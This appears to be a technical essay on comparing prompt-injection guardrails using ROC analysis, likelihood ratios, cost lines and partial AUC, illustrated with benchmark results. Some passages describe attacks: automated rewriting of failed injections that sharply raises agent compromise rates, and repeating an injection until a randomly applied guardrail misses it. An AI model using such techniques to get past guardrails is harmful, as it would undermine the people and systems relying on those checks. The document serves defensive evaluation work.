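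Wixted and Mickes, in *ROC Analysis Measures Objective Discriminability for any Eyewitness Identification Procedure*, answer that the police need to sort guilty suspects from innocent ones, and already know that the fillers are innocent. They use an experiment in which lineups led to more correct identifications (67% against 61%) and far fewer false ones (10% against 42%) than "showups", where the witness sees only the suspect. To test whether the fillers merely drew mistaken choices away from innocent suspects, Wixted and Mickes modelled a lineup and a showup with the same d′. The fillers drew choices away from guilty and innocent suspects alike, and the two ROC curves nearly coincided. So fillers alone would not explain the large advantage in the experiment.

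Part of the disagreement is about what discriminability means. Wixted and Mickes (2018), in *Theoretical vs. empirical discriminability*, accept that the measured area under the ROC curve and a model's d′ can rank two procedures in opposite orders. The area describes how well witnesses sort suspects, while d′ describes memory signals that nobody can observe and depends on the researcher's choice of model. They argue that policy should be based on the area. This seems right for guardrails too, since an operator cares more about which prompts get flagged than about the hypothetical bell curves behind d′.

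The objection about fillers mostly doesn't apply to guardrails, because they normally judge one input at a time. It does apply to guards with a third label, such as Qwen3Guard's "controversial", because merging that label with "safe" or "unsafe" loses information. Both sides' methods need more than one pair of rates per procedure, since the critics also want to separate responses by confidence.

Repeating the original experiments could not have settled the matter. If two procedures differ only in how readily witnesses choose, the gap in their ratios is real and will appear in every careful replication. It is a mistake to read that gap as a difference in accuracy, and more data makes the mistake look better supported. The same happens with guardrails. Suppose two vendors sell the same detector, the one with unequal spreads, but one sets the threshold at 1 and the other at 2. Their d′ values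 will differ by 0.33. If each vendor tests on its own sample of 100 bad and 100 benign prompts, the gap is smaller than its standard error, and a cautious reader would ignore it. With 1,000 of each, the gap is nearly three standard errors, and the same reader would probably conclude that one vendor's detector is better.

### Unequal spreads in language models

How far d′ drifts depends on the slope of the z-ROC, and there is some evidence on slopes for language models, though not for guardrails. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, had three models with seven or eight billion parameters answer 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, for 168,000 trials. (Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word.) Each answer's score was the average log-probability the model gave to the answer's tokens. Correct answers took the place of bad inputs and wrong answers that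 of benign ones, so the ROC curve showed how well the score separated correct answers from wrong ones.

The z-ROC slope was below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature. On one of the two question sets, at temperature 1, the slope was 0.63 and 0.57 for the two models trained to follow instructions and 0.78 for the one without that training. At a slope of 0.6, raising the threshold by one standard deviation of the lower distribution changes d′ by 0.4, which equals the entire difference in d′ between detectors A and B.

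The evidence for unequal spreads is less consistent than the slopes alone suggest. Cacioli also fitted two bell curves to the same data, and the ratio of their standard deviations should match the slope. For the model without instruction training, the ratio was 1.17, but the slope was below 1. The scores probably don't follow bell curves closely, in which case a formula with a free slope is also only an approximation.

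Cacioli also tested whether temperature acts as a pure threshold setting, and it doesn't. Between the lowest and highest temperatures, the criterion shifted, but AUC also rose by 0.07 to 0.15. The models also gave fewer correct answers, with one model's share falling from 59% to 34%. A higher temperature changes the answers and spreads out their scores, so the higher AUC doesn't imply greater knowledge. Instructions to answer more cautiously also failed to move the criterion cleanly, and somewhat reduced the models' ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Developers therefore can't assume that telling an LLM-based guardrail to be stricter will move it along the same ROC curve.

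Answering trivia is a different task from spotting attacks, and a guardrail's slope may be closer to 1 or on the other side of it. The slope can't be determined without the scores, so a single d′ for a guardrail, or for a model's refusals, is an estimate with an unknown error, though it may still be the best one available. Brady and colleagues recommend d′ as the default when only yes/no data exist, alongside both rates and a check against other indices. Swets accepts d′ or a close relative in that situation, and considers the choice better supported when the two error rates are nearly equal. Many guardrails have very unequal error rates because their vendors accept more missed attacks to keep false alarms rare.

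## What can be concluded when each guardrail has only one point?

Many guardrails, including Microsoft's Prompt Shields, don't return the scores needed to estimate the slope of a z-ROC, and Google Cloud's Model Armor gives at most three operating points. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had general-purpose language models label web pages 1 if they contained a prompt injection and 0 otherwise, so each of those models has a single point. Some comparisons between single points are still conclusive, even without assuming that scores follow bell curves.

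### When one point dominates another

Chen and colleagues used a test set of 9,175 pairs of pages, each made up of a page with an injection and a clean copy. They report accuracy and false-positive rates, and because half of the pages contain injections, we can calculate recall from these. On HTML pages, GPT-6 Astra has a recall of 0.965 and a false-positive rate of 0.143, while Qwen 3.7 Max has a recall of 0.959 and a false-positive rate of 0.197. Astra therefore catches more attacks and raises fewer false alarms.

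One point dominates another if it has higher recall or a lower false-positive rate and is no worse on the other measure. The guardrail with the dominating point is the better choice at those settings, however harmful misses and false alarms are and however common attacks are. Only a factor other than these two rates, such as price or speed, could justify choosing the other guardrail.

Dominance also implies that, if both models had a threshold, Astra's ROC curve would be higher than Qwen's at every false-positive rate from 0.143 to 0.197. Making Qwen stricter until its false-positive rate fell to 0.143 could not raise its recall above 0.959, and making Astra more lenient until its false-positive rate rose to 0.197 could not lower its recall below 0.965.

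Outside that interval the order can reverse. The detector with unequal spreads from the previous section has a recall of 0.500 at a false-positive rate of 0.023. It dominates an equal-variance detector with a d′ of 1.8, which has a recall of 0.468 at a false-positive rate of 0.03. But if an operator can tolerate a false-positive rate of 0.159, the equal-variance detector catches 79% of attacks and the other catches 75%.

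### When one guardrail catches more and the other raises fewer false alarms

In most comparisons, neither point dominates the other. Suppose guardrail G has a false-positive rate of 0.05 and a recall of 0.80, and a stricter guardrail has a false-positive rate of 0.02 and a recall of 0.30. G has higher recall but also a higher false-positive rate, so we can't yet say which is better.

However, G's operator could apply it to a random 40% of inputs and let the others through unchecked. This multiplies both rates by 0.4, giving a false-positive rate of 0.02 and a recall of 0.32, which is higher than the rival's recall of 0.30 at the same false-positive rate. By changing the percentage, the operator can reach any point on the straight line, or chord, between G and the corner (0, 0), where a guardrail never flags anything. Provost and Fawcett prove in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*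 that using a weighted coin to choose between any two classifiers can achieve any point on the line between them.

Few operators would want to run such a mixture, since an attacker could repeat an injection until it went unchecked. But it is useful for comparing guardrails. If G can match a rival's lower false-positive rate by randomly passing some inputs unchecked, and still catch more injections, then the rival's lower rate gives it no advantage over G.

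The same argument fails against a rival at (0.02, 0.50), because 0.32 is less than 0.50. G might still be the better detector. If it fits the equal-variance model, a higher threshold would give it a recall of about 0.67 at a false-positive rate of 0.02. But that estimate depends on the model, so G's single point isn't enough to establish that recall.

We can compare G with a more lenient rival by mixing G with a policy of flagging everything. Suppose the rival has a false-positive rate of 0.30 and a recall of 0.82. If G's operator blocks a random 26% of inputs without checking them and follows G on the rest, the false-positive rate rises to 0.30 and recall to 0.85. G therefore beats this rival too, even though the rival catches more attacks than G alone.

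The slopes of the two lines are known in medicine as likelihood ratios. With h for recall and f for the false-positive rate, they are

$$LR_+ = \frac{h}{f}, \qquad LR_- = \frac{1-h}{1-f}$$

A guardrail's positive likelihood ratio is the slope of the line from (0, 0) to its point, and higher is better. It is 16 for G, 15 for the rival at (0.02, 0.30) and 25 for the rival at (0.02, 0.50). The negative likelihood ratio is the slope of the line from that point to (1, 1), and lower is better. It is 0.21 for G and 0.26 for the rival at (0.30, 0.82).

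Biggerstaff (2000), in *Comparing diagnostic tests*, used these ratios to compare medical tests with one point each. The two lines through a test's point, extended across the ROC graph, divide it into four regions. A competitor above both lines is better overall, and one below both is worse overall. In the other two regions, the competitor has one better ratio and one worse. The documentation of *LRgraph*, a function that draws Biggerstaff's graph, includes a test at (0.20, 0.80) and a competitor at (0.40, 0.82). The competitor has higher recall but lies below both lines, because its two extra detections per hundred sick patients do not make up for 20 extra false alarms per hundred healthy ones.

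The positive likelihood ratio is the same quantity as the diagnosticity ratio used in research on police lineups. It misled researchers there because it usually rises when a detector becomes stricter. In the argument about G, a low ratio counts against a rival only if the rival is stricter than G. Strictness should have raised that rival's ratio, so a ratio lower than G's shows a real weakness.

Likelihood ratios alone don't settle the choice between detectors A and B. A is the better detector and has the strict threshold. Its point is (0.011, 0.460), and B's is (0.184, 0.816). A's positive ratio is about 43 and B's is 4.4, so a flag from A is much stronger evidence of an attack. But A's negative ratio is 0.55 and B's is 0.23, so an input that B lets through is more likely to be safe. *Information Graphs Incorporating Predictive Values of Disease Forecasts* (Hughes, Reed and McRoberts, 2020)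 describes a similar pair of crop-disease forecasts, at (0.156, 0.833) and (0.010, 0.390), where each also has one better ratio. Choosing between such points requires some information about how harmful each kind of error is.

### What a miss and a false alarm cost

Let π be the base rate, the share of all traffic that is bad. If a miss costs C_M and a false alarm costs C_F, the expected cost per input is

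$$\text{cost} = \pi\,(1-h)\,C_M + (1-\pi)\,f\,C_F$$

The first term is the chance that an input is an attack and gets through, times the cost of a miss. The second is the chance that it is benign and gets flagged, times the cost of a false alarm. Setting the costs of two points equal and rearranging gives

$$\frac{h_2-h_1}{f_2-f_1} = \frac{(1-\pi)\,C_F}{\pi\,C_M} = m$$

All points with the same expected cost therefore lie on a straight line with slope m, which Provost and Fawcett call an iso-performance line. Lines nearer the top left corner of the ROC graph have lower expected costs. A high m means that false alarms matter more overall, because each one has a high cost or because benign inputs are numerous. The formula assumes that all misses have the same cost, but a tester can relax this assumption by counting an especially harmful attack several times.

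The line from A to B has a slope of (0.816 − 0.460)/(0.184 − 0.011), or about 2.05. B is the better setting when m is below 2.05, and A is better when m is above it.

Suppose one input in a hundred is an attack. Among 10,000 inputs, A misses 54 of the 100 attacks and raises 106 false alarms, while B misses 18 attacks and raises 1,822 false alarms. Choosing B prevents about 36 misses but adds about 1,716 false alarms, or 48 for each miss prevented. B is therefore the better choice only if a miss does more harm than about 48 false alarms.

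Never flagging and always flagging are also options, and adding them gives four ranges at this base rate:

| A miss costs as much as | Cheapest policy |
|---|---|
| fewer than 2.3 false alarms | flag nothing |
| 2.3 to 48 false alarms | A |
| 48 to 440 false alarms | B |
| more than 440 false alarms | flag everything |

With 99 benign inputs for every attack, the lower outer limit is 99 divided by A's positive likelihood ratio, which is 2.3, and the upper outer limit is 99 divided by B's negative likelihood ratio, which is about 440.

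A ranking by balanced accuracy also depends on an unstated cost ratio. Points with equal balanced accuracy lie on a line with a slope of 1, so the ranking suits an operator whose m is 1. With one attack per hundred inputs, that operator considers a miss as bad as 99 false alarms. B is the better choice at that ratio, but A is better for an operator who would accept only 20 false alarms to prevent a miss.

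### Which guardrails could be best for someone?

With more than two guardrails, we can find every point that has the lowest expected cost for some combination of costs and base rate. If we plot all the points on the ROC graph together with (0, 0) and (1, 1) and stretch a string tightly over the top of them, the string follows the upper edge of the ROC convex hull. Provost and Fawcett prove that, for any m, some corner of this edge has the lowest expected cost. A point below the edge never has the lowest expected cost.

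A guardrail can lie below the ROC convex hull even if no single rival dominates it. Wang, Emmerich and colleagues (2013) point out in *Convex Hull-Based Multi-objective Genetic Programming for Maximizing ROC Performance* that a mixture of two other classifiers may still beat it. This is true of GPT-5.5 in Chen and colleagues' results for HTML pages. Which model is best depends on how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. The last column below gives the range of that number for which each model is the best of those Chen and colleagues prompted, assuming that one page in a hundred is attacked.

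| Model | False-positive rate | Recall | F1 | Cheapest if a miss costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.040 | 0.80 | 0.865 | 5 to 60 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.143 | 0.965 | 0.916 | 60 to 450 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.210 | 0.976 | 0.893 | never |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.253 | 0.989 | 0.882 | 450 to 6,800 |

GPT-5.5 has a higher F1 than Opus 5.5, but a mixture of Astra and Sonnet 5 would catch slightly more attacks than GPT-5.5 with the same number of false alarms. The difference is only about 30 of 9,175 attacks, so another sample of pages could put GPT-5.5 on the hull. Even then, it would be the best choice only for a narrow range of relative weights on misses and false alarms. Opus 5.5 has the lowest F1 in the table, but it is the best of the four for an operator who considers a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

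The table leaves out Claude Fable 5.1 because it refused to judge 42% of the attacked HTML pages and 18% of the clean ones. On the pages it judged, its F1 was 0.904 and its false-positive rate was 0.065. If the surrounding software blocks the unjudged pages, Fable 5.1 is at (0.236, 0.943), and Astra dominates it. If the software lets them through, Fable 5.1 is at about (0.053, 0.52), and Opus 5.5 dominates it. Opus 5.5 also left about 5% of pages unjudged, mostly by refusing, but that is too few to change this result.

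Chen and colleagues also trained a small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, which reached (0.014, 0.980) on HTML pages. When it is added to the graph, Sonnet 5 is the only prompted model left on the hull, and it is the best choice only if a miss is worse than about 2,400 false alarms. But BrowseSafe-Guard was trained on pages produced by the same process as the test pages, so its lead may be smaller on other pages.

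### Precision when attacks are rare

Precision, the share of a guardrail's flags that are correct, depends on the base rate:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi h}{\pi h + (1-\pi) f}$$

A flag multiplies the odds that an input is an attack by the guardrail's positive likelihood ratio. With one attack per hundred inputs, the odds start at 1 to 99. A flag from A raises them to about 43 to 99, a probability of 30%. A flag from B raises them to 4.4 to 99, or about 4%.

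| Base rate | Precision of A | Precision of B | B is cheaper if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 82% | 0.5 false alarms |
| 10% | 83% | 33% | 4.4 false alarms |
| 1% | 30% | 4% | 48 false alarms |
| 0.1% | 4% | 0.4% | 490 false alarms |

Each guardrail's recall and true negative rate are the same in every row. A has higher precision than B at every base rate because its positive likelihood ratio is higher. That doesn't make A the better choice in every row, because precision doesn't count missed attacks, and A misses three times as many as B.

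A balanced test set can make precision look much higher than it will be in use. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages on platforms with young users. On English messages about social engineering, it flagged 92.5% of the harmful messages and 4.3% of the harmless. About half of the test messages were harmful, and 96% of the flags were correct. If one message in a hundred were harmful, the same rates would give a precision of about 18%. Tuzhykov's cautious estimate, which uses the unfavourable end of both confidence intervals, is 8%. The harmless messages were deliberately hard, so ordinary traffic might produce fewer false alarms. Tuzhykov advises platforms to measure the false-positive rate on their own messages.

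The pages in *BrowseSafe++* give some indication of a classifier's precision in deployment. Chen and colleagues took most of them from the traffic of a deployed browser agent, whose injection classifier flagged about 603,000 pages in just over a year. They added about 550,000 pages that matched suspicious phrases, removed duplicates, and had three language models judge each remaining page twice. Only 58,036 pages received at least four of the six votes for injection. Even if the classifier had flagged all of those, only about one in ten of its flags would have been correct by that standard.

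### How often does an operator know the costs and the base rate?

One point per guardrail is enough to choose between fixed products if the operator knows the costs and the base rate. But Provost and Fawcett write that both "seldom are known precisely" and often change. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) makes the same point about base rates and recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of them.

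The base rate for web pages is very uncertain. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion addresses from a crawl of the public web and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 per million. They searched for known phrases, so they will have missed injections with unusual wording. The pages were on only 285 of nearly 25 million hosts, so an agent's exposure depends heavily on which sites it visits. At 8 per million, B would be better than A only if a miss were worse than about 60,000 false alarms.

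The harm from a miss is no easier to estimate, because a missed injection does harm only if the main model obeys it. Chen and colleagues tested seven agents and found that the original injections succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks. When an automated attacker rewrote each failed injection, with up to 64 attempts in total, success rose to between 31% and 95%, with a more than hundredfold increase for GPT-5.5. The average harm from a miss can therefore vary greatly with the attacker's effort. If 2% of missed injections succeed, the threshold of 48 false alarms per miss corresponds to about 2,400 false alarms per successful attack.

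Researchers sometimes assume a ratio. For example, *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), a study of how security teams sort alerts, treats a missed attack as ten times as bad as a false alarm. With that ratio, B's errors do less total harm than A's only when more than about 4.7% of inputs are attacks.

An operator needs to know only whether m is above or below the break-even slope, and rough ranges may be enough to tell. Provost and Fawcett give an example in which a false alarm costs $10 to $20 and a miss costs $200 to $250, so a miss is 10 to 25 times as expensive. With those figures, A is cheaper across the whole range when fewer than 1.9% of inputs are attacks, and B is cheaper across the whole range when more than 4.7% are. Between those base rates, the operator has to narrow the estimates or average over them. *The VOROS* (Ratigan and Cowen, 2025) proposes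 a measure that averages over the range, but the result depends on how likely the operator considers each value.

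## Must one ROC curve lie above the other, or is a summary number enough?

If an operator can change the threshold on a guardrail that returns scores, they can choose any point on its ROC curve, so two such guardrails should be compared by their curves. If one curve lies above the other everywhere, the guardrail with the higher curve is better. When the curves cross, the better choice depends on which part of the curves the operator will use. Many comparisons leave this out and report only the area under each curve (AUC), which can rank the less useful guardrail first.

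### When one curve lies above the other

One ROC curve dominates another if it is at least as high at every false-positive rate and higher at some. Detector A's curve dominates detector B's because both detectors fit the equal-variance model and A has a higher d′ (2.2) than B (1.8).

If guardrail A's ROC curve dominates B's, meaning it is never lower, A is at least as good a choice for any base rate and any losses from misses and false alarms. Suppose B's operator has found the threshold with the lowest expected loss. A can be set to the same false-positive rate, where its recall is at least as high, so the expected loss from false alarms is the same and the expected loss from misses is no greater. A's own best threshold may reduce the total further. Hsu and Lieli (2021), in *Inference for ROC Curves Based on Estimated Predictive Indices*, also conclude that any decision maker would prefer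 the dominating model, whatever their losses.

The argument holds only if the operator can choose the threshold freely. At the thresholds the products ship with, B can still be the better product for an operator who is very worried about missed attacks.

At equal recall, the dominating detector's precision is at least as high as the other's, because it raises no more false alarms. Sameni (2026), in *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves*, proves this for the whole curve but warns that a dominating detector may still have lower accuracy or a lower F1. That can happen when each detector's threshold is fixed, as it did with A and B. If the thresholds can be changed, the dominating detector can match or beat any F1 the other reaches.

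### Why dominance is more than most decisions need

If scores are normally distributed, each detector's z-ROC is a straight line, and two lines with different slopes always cross. One ROC curve can therefore lie entirely above the other only if the slopes are exactly equal, which will almost never be true of real detectors.

The crossing may not matter, though. Suppose another detector's attack scores have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.2, and its benign scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It catches more attacks than B at every false-positive rate up to 99.99%. The curves cross just above that rate, so the new detector doesn't dominate B, but no operator would run a guardrail there.

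Other crossings occur where they do matter. In *Measuring classifier performance*, Hand (2009) expects crossings to be common because researchers mostly compare classifiers of similar quality, whose curves lie close together. Hand cites a 1998 study by Provost and colleagues that compared several classifiers on ten data sets. Only one of the data sets had a classifier that dominated all the others.

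An operator therefore needs to know which detector is better over the part of the curve that they might use. Sameni calls an advantage over part of the curve local dominance. Sometimes a limit on false alarms determines which part matters. Rough estimates of the base rate and of how much worse a miss is than a false alarm can also determine it, since each combination has its own best threshold. Suppose one input in a hundred is an attack and a miss is 10 to 25 times as bad as a false alarm. B's best false-positive rate then lies between about 1.5% and 4.8%, so its performance at a false-positive rate of 30% is irrelevant.

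Even within that range, another detector's curve may rise above a dent in the first detector's curve without being the better choice for any user. As long as the other curve stays below the first curve's convex hull, every user can find a threshold for the first detector that gives an expected loss no higher than the other detector's.

### A test for dominance

Measured curves wobble, especially when the test set is small, so a curve may cross another by chance. Hsu and Lieli describe a formal test. Its null hypothesis is that detector 1's curve lies on or above detector 2's at every false-positive rate. The test looks for the strongest evidence against this:

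$$S = \sqrt{n}\,\max_{f}\,\frac{\hat R_2(f) - \hat R_1(f)}{\hat\sigma(f)}$$

Here n is the number of prompts, and the two R̂ terms are the measured recalls at false-positive rate f. The denominator is the estimated standard deviation of the gap between them, multiplied by √n. Dividing by it prevents a noisy stretch of the curves from determining the result. This standard deviation can approach zero near the ends of the curves, so Hsu and Lieli set a minimum for it.

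To find out how large S could be by chance, the tester gives every prompt a random weight, recalculates both curves, and records the largest standardised difference between the new gap and the original one. The tester repeats this perhaps 1,000 times and sets the critical value at the level that only 5% of the recorded differences exceed. If S is larger than the critical value, the tester rejects the claim that detector 1 dominates.

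The test is conservative because its critical value is set for the case where the two curves are identical, which is when false rejections are most likely. If detector 1 is clearly better over most of the range, the test wrongly rejects its dominance less than 5% of the time, but it may also miss a small real crossing.

A failure to reject doesn't prove dominance, because the test rarely rejects anything when the test set is small. Running the test in both directions helps. If the tester rejects both claims of dominance, the curves cross, and if the tester rejects neither, the data don't separate the detectors. The tester can also take the maximum over only the false-positive rates in use, which limits the comparison to the range that matters in practice.

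Most of Hsu and Lieli's paper is about correcting for a problem that arises when researchers test a model on the same data they used to fit it. A guardrail tested on new prompts doesn't need that correction.

### AUC and a pair of curves that cross

AUC, the chance that a random bad input scores above a random benign one, is also the average recall over all false-positive rates. This is because if the threshold is the score of a random benign input, the false-positive rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the recall is the chance that a random bad input scores higher.

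A dominating curve always has the larger area, but a larger area doesn't imply dominance. Suppose two detectors, C and D, both give benign examples scores with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For bad examples, C's scores have an average of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 2, while D's have an average of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 1, so D has the same ROC curve as B. The AUC is 0.868 for C and 0.898 for D.

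| False-positive rate | Recall of C | Recall of D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.384 | 0.098 |
| 1% | 0.535 | 0.299 |
| 5% | 0.666 | 0.562 |
| 13.6% | 0.758 | 0.758 |
| 30% | 0.838 | 0.899 |
| 50% | 0.894 | 0.964 |

At a false-positive rate of 1%, C catches 535 of every 1,000 attacks and D catches 299. The curves cross near 13.6%, where a threshold of 1.1 gives both detectors the same recall. C has about 0.013 more area under its curve to the left of the crossing, and D has about 0.043 more to the right because that region is more than six times as wide. D's higher AUC therefore comes entirely from settings that would block more than about one in seven benign inputs.

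Weighing misses against false alarms gives a similar result. If one input in a hundred is an attack and both operators choose their best thresholds, C has the lower expected loss unless a miss is more than about 96 times as bad as a false alarm.

### Hand's objection and a reply

Hand knew that AUC can mislead when curves cross, but he thought it a more serious fault that AUC weighs the two kinds of error differently for different classifiers.

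To follow the argument, consider an operator who knows the costs. Flagging an input is worthwhile when the probable harm of letting it through exceeds the probable harm of a false alarm. With a cost of C_M for a miss and C_F for a false alarm, this happens when

$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{score}) > k, \qquad k = \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

An operator who considers a false alarm nine times as bad as a miss has a k of 0.9 and should flag only inputs that are at least 90% likely to be bad. The best threshold therefore depends on k, and every threshold is best for some value of k.

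Hand then averages the cost over many operators, each with the best threshold for their own k. If the thresholds follow the distribution of all the scores in the test set, and costs are scaled so that C_F + C_M = 1, the average is

$$2\pi(1-\pi)(1-\text{AUC})$$

where π is the share of bad inputs. Ranking detectors by AUC is therefore the same as ranking them by this average cost. But the scores come from the detector, so the mix of operators in the average does too. On a test set with equal numbers of bad and benign prompts, operators with a k above 0.9 make up about 26% of the average for C and only about 20% for D. How bad a false alarm is should depend on the application, and has nothing to do with which detector is being graded. Hand compares this to measuring two people with rulers whose units depend on their heights.

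Hand's alternative, the H-measure, uses the same distribution of k for every detector. The original default was symmetric and peaked at k = 0.5, where both errors are equally bad. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012) replaced it in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*, after hearing from researchers with very rare positive cases, who would not normally treat the two errors alike. The new default peaks where k equals the base rate. If one input in a hundred is an attack, the peak corresponds to an operator who considers a miss as bad as 99 false alarms.

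The distribution is very wide, so its peak describes it poorly. At that base rate, about half of its weight goes to operators who consider a miss less than 2.4 times as bad as a false alarm. Hand and Anagnostopoulos still recommend that researchers choose their own distribution where they can.

The H-measure's ranking of C and D depends on the base rate. Under either default, D ranks higher on a balanced test set and C ranks higher at one attack per hundred inputs. AUC ranks D higher in both cases.

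Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that the inconsistency comes from Hand's assumption that operators always find the best threshold. They consider this too optimistic, since many users know nothing about ROC curves and a threshold that is best on one data set may not be best on the next. They instead set the threshold to the score of a randomly chosen input, and draw the costs separately from a uniform distribution. The expected loss, with the two costs now scaled to add up to 2, is

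$$2\pi(1-\pi)(1-\text{AUC}) + \frac{\pi^2 + (1-\pi)^2}{2}$$

This expected loss also falls linearly as AUC rises, and the distribution of costs is now the same for every detector. So AUC can be read as a consistent measure of cost for an operator who ignores the costs when setting the threshold. Even a perfect detector has an expected loss of 0.25 on a balanced test set, because most randomly chosen thresholds are bad.

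For anyone who does want to assume the best thresholds, Flach and colleagues recommend the area under the cost curve, which plots the lowest achievable loss against the relative weight of the two errors. *Maintaining AUC and H-measure over time* (2021) points out that the H-measure's loss includes the base rate separately. In the cost curve, the weight already combines costs and base rate, so the area under it ranks D slightly ahead of C at every base rate.

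Both sides agree that AUC is a sound measure of ranking. They disagree about which hypothetical operators to average over, and neither average helps much when a real operator has narrower needs. Ratigan and Cowen make this point with data on credit card fraud, where a classifier with a lower AUC did better over some ranges of costs and base rates. Someone who can't accept more than 1% false positives should choose C, even though D does better on both AUC and the cost curve.

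### Measures for the part of the curve in use

Several measures concentrate on a narrower region or a more specific question. Here are their values for C and D.

| Measure | C | D | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.868 | 0.898 | which detector ranks inputs better overall |
| Average recall at false-positive rates up to 10% | 0.64 | 0.52 | which to choose when false alarms have a ceiling but the exact setting is open |
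| Recall at a false-positive rate of 1% | 0.535 | 0.299 | which to choose when the allowance for false alarms is fixed |
| Precision at a recall of 50%, with one attack per hundred inputs | 0.45 | 0.12 | whether staff can afford to investigate every flag |

Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is the easiest of these to connect to a deployment. If a service receives 100,000 benign inputs a day and its staff can handle 1,000 false alarms, the relevant rate is 1%. Liu reports recall at 1% because an agent's detector sees far more benign tool outputs than injected ones. The choice of 1% is still somewhat arbitrary, and reporting recall at 0.1% and 5% as well lets readers see whether the ranking holds. Liu sets each threshold using the same benign outputs that measure the false-positive rate, which favours the detectors. An operator has to set the threshold in advance, and the false-positive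 rate on new traffic may be higher.

Partial AUC is the area under only part of the ROC curve, usually from a false-positive rate of 0 up to some ceiling F. Dividing the area by F gives the average recall in that range:

$$\frac{1}{F}\int_0^F \text{recall}(f)\,df$$

The partial area under the curve suits a benchmark for many operators who all want few false alarms but will choose different thresholds. Two curves can still cross below the false alarm ceiling without the partial area showing it. Readers also need to know which formula was used, because some testers report the raw area and others rescale it so that guessing scores 0.5. For C, with a ceiling of 10%, the raw area is 0.064, the average recall (the raw area divided by the ceiling) is 0.64, and the rescaled score is 0.81.

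A precision-recall curve shows what share of flags is correct at each level of recall. It suits a security team that has to investigate every flag, but only if the tester draws it for the base rate the team will face. When C and D each catch half of the attacks, their precision is 99% and 93% on a balanced test set, but 45% and 12% when one input in a hundred is an attack. At that rate, D's staff would investigate about seven false alarms for every attack they caught, and C's staff about one.

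The base rate doesn't affect which detector is ahead at a given recall, so the precision-recall curves of C and D cross at the same recall as their ROC curves, 0.758. But when one input in a hundred is an attack, both detectors have a precision of only about 5% at that recall. D's advantage at higher recall therefore adds very little to the area under its precision-recall curve, so C has the larger area.

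### A reversal in Sheltron and a doubtful one in PIDS-Bench

Liu found a real case in which AUC and recall at 1% disagree. Sheltron, a small detector from 2026, normally classifies a tool output without the user's request as input. Its input format can include the user's goal, so Liu also ran it with the user's task added. The test used 432 injected and 585 benign tool outputs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks.

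With the task included, Sheltron ranked inputs better overall, raising its AUC from 0.86 to 0.91. But its recall at a false-positive rate of 1% fell from 20.1% to 9.0%, so it caught about 39 injections instead of 87. A developer who looked only at AUC would have adopted the change.

Extra information about the task probably helped Sheltron separate typical injections from typical benign outputs, but also led it to give a few benign outputs very high scores. Keeping false alarms at 1% then requires a threshold above those scores, and most injections fall below it. With 585 benign outputs, the threshold depends on only about six of them, so the size of the drop in recall is uncertain. However, recall at 1% false alarms also fell on the three other injection test sets in the study. Sheltron's documentation doesn't describe this use of the goal field, so the result may be weak evidence about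 detectors trained to use the user's task.

Shire and Kim (2026) report what looks like a second case in *PIDS-Bench*. They trained two injection detectors, one based on the language model DeBERTa and the other on the smaller DistilBERT. DeBERTa has the higher full AUC, 0.9983 against 0.9974. But for false-positive rates below 10%, they give a partial AUC of 0.850 for DeBERTa and 0.937 for DistilBERT, and conclude that DistilBERT ranks inputs better where false alarms are rare.

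These partial figures can't come from the same curves as the full AUCs, if partial AUC means average recall. Recall can't exceed 1 at false-positive rates above the ceiling F, so the full AUC sets a minimum for the average recall below it:

$$\text{average recall below } F \;\geq\; 1 - \frac{1 - \text{AUC}}{F}$$

With a ceiling of 10%, the minimum is 0.983 for DeBERTa and 0.974 for DistilBERT, well above both reported values. Rescaling so that guessing scores 0.5 would raise these minimums further. The reported values can't be raw areas either, because a raw area can't exceed 0.1 at this ceiling.

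Recall at a 1% false-positive rate gives another check. Shire and Kim report 0.984 for DeBERTa and 0.963 for DistilBERT on their ordinary test prompts. Since recall can't fall as the false-positive rate rises, DeBERTa's recall is at least 0.984 from 1% to 10%. Even if it caught nothing below 1%, its average recall from 0% to 10% would be 0.886, which is more than 0.850.

Shire and Kim don't give a formula for partial AUC or state which prompts they used for it, so the figures may describe different data or contain an error. Their recall figures at 1% rank the detectors in the same order as the full AUC does, so DeBERTa is the better-supported choice at that setting on ordinary prompts.

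## What happens to prompt-injection rankings when false-positive rates are equalised?

Comparing detectors' recall at the same false-positive rate removes the effect of some being set more strictly than others. Researchers who test prompt-injection detectors this way often choose a rate of 1%, because applications receive far more benign inputs than attacks. At that rate, some detectors that look good at their default thresholds detect almost no attacks. However, the new ranking often changes on another test set.

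### Meta's first Prompt Guard

Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025), in *PromptShield*, assembled about 24,000 test prompts to resemble a language model provider's traffic. Some were ordinary chatbot requests, all benign. Others imitated requests from applications, and many of these contained injections. The team ran Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate |
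|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (default) | 22.8% | 2.9% |
| 0.999 | 17.0% | 1.8% |
| 0.99988 | 12.8% | 1.0% |

Reducing the false-positive rate to 1% removed more than two fifths of Prompt Guard's detections, leaving a recall of 12.8%. Meta had reported a recall of 71% at the same false-positive rate on its own test, so a stricter threshold can't explain the difference. Different test prompts probably explain most of it. Jacob and colleagues also counted only Prompt Guard's "injection" label, not its separate label for jailbreaks, which may have lowered its recall.

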